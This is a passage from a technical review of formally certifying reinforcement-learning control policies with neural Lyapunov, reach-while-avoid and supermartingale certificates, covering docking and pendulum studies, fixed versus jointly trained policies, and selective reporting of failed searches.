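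They call such paths spurious, because a path through cells need not match any real trajectory. For example, suppose the closed loop is 0.7x and one cell is the interval from 1 to 2. The state 1.9 moves to 1.33, which is in the same cell, so the graph has an arrow from the cell to itself. But every trajectory leaves the cell within two steps, since even one that starts at 2 moves to 1.4 and then to 0.98. Longer false cycles arise in the same way, when the graph joins a step into one state in a cell to a step out of a different state in that cell. By contrast, the limit cycles and chattering described earlier occur in real trajectories.

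### Training the policy and certificate together

In a companion study, Mandal and colleagues obtained a complete proof of docking, but they trained the policy jointly with a reach-while-avoid certificate. Before that, they had trained ordinary PPO policies of several sizes and simulated 4,000 trajectories with each.

| Hidden layers | Docked | Obeyed the speed limit | Average steps to dock |
|---|---|---|---|
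| 2 of 8 units | 100% | 11% | 389 |
| 2 of 16 units | 100% | 30% | 50 |
| 2 of 32 units | 100% | 5% | 59 |
| 2 of 64 units | 100% | 100% | 55 |
| 2 of 200 units | 100% | 92% | 51 |

Policies learned to dock easily but had trouble learning to obey the speed limit. The policy with 32 units per layer docked every time but broke the limit in 95% of trajectories, so no search could have certified both properties. Many trajectories also spiraled, which made it hard to find a property that holds at every step.

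For the joint training, the researchers used a policy with two layers of 20 ReLU units and a certificate with two layers of 30. They ran each setting five times, allowing 12 hours per run. The plain certificate leaves V free everywhere, while the filtered one fixes V's values in the goal and unsafe sets.

| Start within | Certificate | Verified runs | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | plain | 1 of 5 | |
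| 2 m | plain | 0 of 5 | |
| 2 m | filtered | 5 of 5 | 1.9 hours |
| 3 m | filtered | 2 of 5 | 1.8 hours |
| 4 m | filtered | 0 of 5 | |
| 11 m | five filtered stages | 5 of 5 | 7.7 hours |

Distances are per coordinate, and the averages include only successful runs. The plain certificate failed in nearly every run even though the policy could change, so an adjustable policy doesn't guarantee success. Filtering helped a great deal without making the task easier, which suggests that many of the plain certificate's failures came from the learner.

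The composed certificate splits the journey into stages, each with its own policy and certificate. The first policy brings the spacecraft to the target from within 3 m. The second brings it from within 5 m into the region that the first certificate covers, and so on up to 11 m. A simple rule determines which of the five policies to use.

The proof does not require these policies to be different, so someone with a fixed policy could use it at every stage and train only a new certificate for each stage. They would not need one function V that covers the whole journey, but any detour or violation of the speed limit would remain.

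The proof allows docking to be very slow. V starts at no more than 1 and has to fall by only 0.0000001 per step. If V never goes below −10, its value in the goal set, docking could take up to 110 million steps. In simulation, the larger PPO policies took about 50 steps.

### Policies under random disturbances

A paper with "verification" in its title may still change the policy it checks. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) begin *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* with the problem of checking a given policy, but their program updates the policy along with the certificate. They state that it therefore solves a different problem, policy synthesis. The learning rate is 0.0005 for the certificate and 0.00005 for the policy, so the policy probably changes more slowly.

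Their certificate, V, is a supermartingale of the kind described in the previous section. V is at most 1 at every starting state and at least 1/(1 − ρ) at every unsafe state, so the system reaches the target safely with probability at least ρ. For ρ = 0.999999, V must be at least a million at the unsafe states. In the pendulum task, some starting states are only 0.3 from an unsafe state, so V needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 3.3 million. A grid check would then need an extremely fine grid.

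Badings and colleagues solve this by training the logarithm of V, which only has to reach 13.8 and can have a Lipschitz constant as low as 46. They also compute tighter bounds on the networks' Lipschitz constants. For the small network ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) + 2·ReLU(x₂ − x₁), multiplying the layers' constants gives a bound of 10, while their method gives the exact value, 4. Both improvements would also help certify a fixed policy.

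The remaining advantage of joint training lies in the margin that the grid check requires. At each grid point, the average fall must exceed the grid spacing times

K = L_V · L_f · (L_π + 1)

where the three constants belong to the certificate, the dynamics and the policy. The training loss includes this product, so the learner can reduce it by making the policy less steep as well as by changing V. With a fixed policy, L_π stays as it is.

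Their verifier also distinguishes two kinds of failure. If a condition fails at the grid point itself, a finer grid can't help, so the verifier returns the point to the learner as a counterexample. If the condition holds there but without enough margin, the verifier first tries smaller cells.

### Four learning algorithms, two settings

In their main tests, Badings and colleagues started from PPO policies trained with a penalty on steepness. To see whether the method depends on that setup, they also trained policies without the penalty, using unmodified implementations of four other actor-critic algorithms (TRPO, TQC, SAC and A2C). Every policy had three hidden layers of 128 units. They varied the number of training steps, then searched for a certificate with ρ = 0.999999. They ran each combination with ten random seeds and counted it as a failure if three or more seeds ran longer than 30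 minutes.

The table gives the average search times for the pendulum with their usual settings.

| Training steps | TRPO | TQC | SAC | A2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 219 s | 206 s | failed | 196 s |
| 100,000 | failed | 279 s | 295 s | 193 s |
| 1,000,000 | 267 s | failed | failed | failed |

Five of the twelve combinations failed at first. The researchers then changed two settings of the learner, the weight on the decrease condition and the grid spacing assumed in the loss. All twelve combinations then succeeded, with average times of 334 to 708 seconds. The initial failures therefore did not show that SAC produces policies that are impossible to certify.

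On two other tasks, a harder linear system and collision avoidance, TQC policies trained for a million steps had succeeded with the old settings but failed with the new ones. Badings and colleagues conclude that the method is reasonably robust to the input policy, but that settings that suit every task are difficult to find.

Longer training also tended to slow the search. The researchers suggest that the policies may have become too specialised in maximizing reward. This would fit the earlier finding that policies visit a narrower range of states as they improve, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

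The method soon becomes unreliable as the number of state variables grows. Badings and colleagues obtained certificates for two systems with three variables, but one of these was not certified at the highest probability. For a drone model with four variables, preliminary searches with ρ up to 0.9999 succeeded within 90 minutes for only five of ten seeds.

### Trying again with a new seed

Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025), in *VeRecycle*, needed certified policies as the starting point for a different question. A simulated robot moves between nine rooms without touching the walls, and its state is just its position. For each of nine tasks, such as moving from one room to the next, they followed this procedure:

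1. Train a policy with PPO for a million steps.
2. Search for a certificate with ρ = 0.5, using Badings and colleagues' program.
3. If the search fails, return to step 1 with a new random seed, up to ten times.
4. If it succeeds, search for the highest ρ that the program can certify.

This is sensible if one just needs some certified policy, but Lutz and colleagues don't report the number of restarts, so readers can't tell how often the search failed. Suppose the search succeeds on only one policy in five. The first attempt and ten restarts would still give a 91% chance of finding a certifiable policy for a given task, while someone who has to certify one particular policy would have a 20% chance.

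Their main contribution does keep the policy fixed, along with its certificate. They ask how much of the guarantee survives if the dynamics change in a known part of the state space, for instance because of a wet floor. If c is the lowest value of the certificate in the changed area, and c is at least 1, the new guarantee is

min(ρ, 1 − 1/c)

The system has at most a 1/c probability of reaching a state where the certificate is c or more, so it rarely enters the changed area, regardless of how it behaves there. In one example, the guarantee falls from 0.88 to 0.70 with no new training.

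For the full journey across the building, Lutz and colleagues compared three ways to recover from such a change. Reusing the old certificates gave an average guarantee of 0.38, and starting a new search from them gave 0.42. Searching from scratch gave only 0.20, so such a search can evidently miss a better certificate that already exists. Reuse took about a thousandth of the computing time of complete recertification.

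### Which proofs left the policy unchanged?

Lechner and colleagues left their PPO policies unchanged after training, as did Yin and colleagues with their pendulum policy. In both cases the original training had made certification easier, by limiting the steepness of Lechner's policies and setting all biases in Yin's policy to zero.

Neustroev and colleagues also verify a given policy, but their theory assumes that the policy's action is zero at the goal, that random disturbances vanish there, and that the closed loop has continuous derivatives. A closed loop with a ReLU policy generally doesn't meet the last condition.

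The table compares these attempts with Long and colleagues' sampled checks. The last column gives the most likely explanation for each result, though none of the experiments isolates the cause.

| System | Policy | Method | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docking | PPO, 2 layers of 256, fixed | Induction | Counterexamples in many regions | Long detours |
| Docking | PPO, retrained with 2 layers of 20, then fixed | Induction | One property proved, docking unproved | Direct routes, small network |
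| Docking | PPO | Grid reachability | False cycles | Cells too coarse |
| Docking | Trained jointly, five policies | Reach-while-avoid | Proved from up to 11 m | Short stages, adjustable policies |
| Pendulum | TRPO, TQC, SAC, A2C, then adjusted | Supermartingale | 7 of 12 combinations, then 12 of 12 | Settings of the learner |
| Nine rooms | PPO, new seeds allowed, then adjusted | Supermartingale | Certified policies for nine tasks | Repeated attempts |
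| Pendulum, linear system | PPO, fixed | Supermartingale | Proved that the system reaches the target | Policies with low steepness |
| Pendulum | Reinforcement learning, fixed | Lyapunov function | Proved within 42° of upright | Goal an equilibrium by construction |
| Pendulum, cart and pole | PPO, SAC, TD-MPC, fixed | Multi-step Lyapunov condition | Passed sampled checks, no proof | Too costly to verify formally |

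The pendulum policy of Yin and colleagues is the only fixed policy from reinforcement learning with a formal proof of convergence to the goal. The other formal proofs for fixed policies establish weaker results.

These weaker results should not count as Lyapunov successes, and a failed induction or reachability check does not mean that a search for a Lyapunov function failed. The original docking policy failed a test based on two fixed sums, but a learned Lyapunov function might have allowed for its detours. Mandal and colleagues do not report searching for one with that policy held fixed.

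### Comparing fixed and adjustable policies

The most direct way to measure the effect of fixing the policy would be to run the same search twice from the same trained policy, allowing only V to change in the first run and both V and the policy to change in the second. Both runs would use the same family of functions, verifier, region and time limit.

None of these studies makes that comparison. In the docking work, the first policy differs from the later successes in network size, reward, starting area and type of proof. Long and colleagues certified both fixed and jointly trained policies, but they checked the fixed ones by sampling and the small jointly trained ones with a verifier. Lutz and colleagues compared old certificates with new searches only for policies that already had a certificate.

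The existing programs could produce the missing data with little extra work. In Badings and colleagues' program, setting the policy's learning rate to zero would keep the policy unchanged. Mandal and colleagues already train V alone for a few iterations before they let the policy change, because a random V would give the policy erratic training signals. Extending that phase to the full 12 hours would give a fixed-policy result for each starting policy.

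A useful comparison would also measure how much the adjustable policy changed. If its actions moved by only 1% and the search then succeeded, the original policy was nearly certifiable, and a small correction might be acceptable in practice. If its actions changed completely, the user would learn little about the original policy from the certificate. The comparison should also include the reward before and after, since joint training can make a policy easier to verify by making it worse at its task.

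### Unreported failures and small tests

Researchers have little reason to publish a failed search, especially when the failure has no clear explanation, so successes are probably more common in papers than in practice. Mandal and colleagues are unusual in describing their failed attempts in detail. Without that account, the docking task would look like a simple success.

Selection also happens within published experiments. The 100% success rate for the composed docking certificates covers only the final stage. Each new stage builds on the fastest successful run of the stage before, and the first policy in the five-stage chain came from a setting where only two runs in five had succeeded. Badings and colleagues count a combination as successful even when two of its ten seeds time out, though they mark these cases in their tables. Long and colleagues left out a cart-pole policy that failed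 from some starting states. These choices are reasonable for showing what a method can do, but they make the results a poor estimate of how often it works on a policy chosen in advance.

The tasks are also small, mostly with two to four state variables, and some require very little control. In Badings and colleagues' easier linear task, every starting state is within 0.05 of the target in one coordinate and already inside the target's range in the other. A single action of size 0.2 in the right direction takes the system into the target from any of them, despite the noise. In their pendulum task, 44% of the starting region is already inside the target. The proofs are not trivial, because the search still has to make V decrease at many states outside the starting region. However, they don't show that the method can handle a long manoeuvre.

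*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) lists scalable certificate discovery and real-world validation among the remaining gaps between theory and deployment. A more informative test of fixed policies would use policies that other people had already trained, choose the regions and time limits in advance, and report the outcome for every policy. For each failure, the report should include results from the tests described earlier, so that readers can tell whether the policy was unstable, the learner was weak, or the verifier was too slow.
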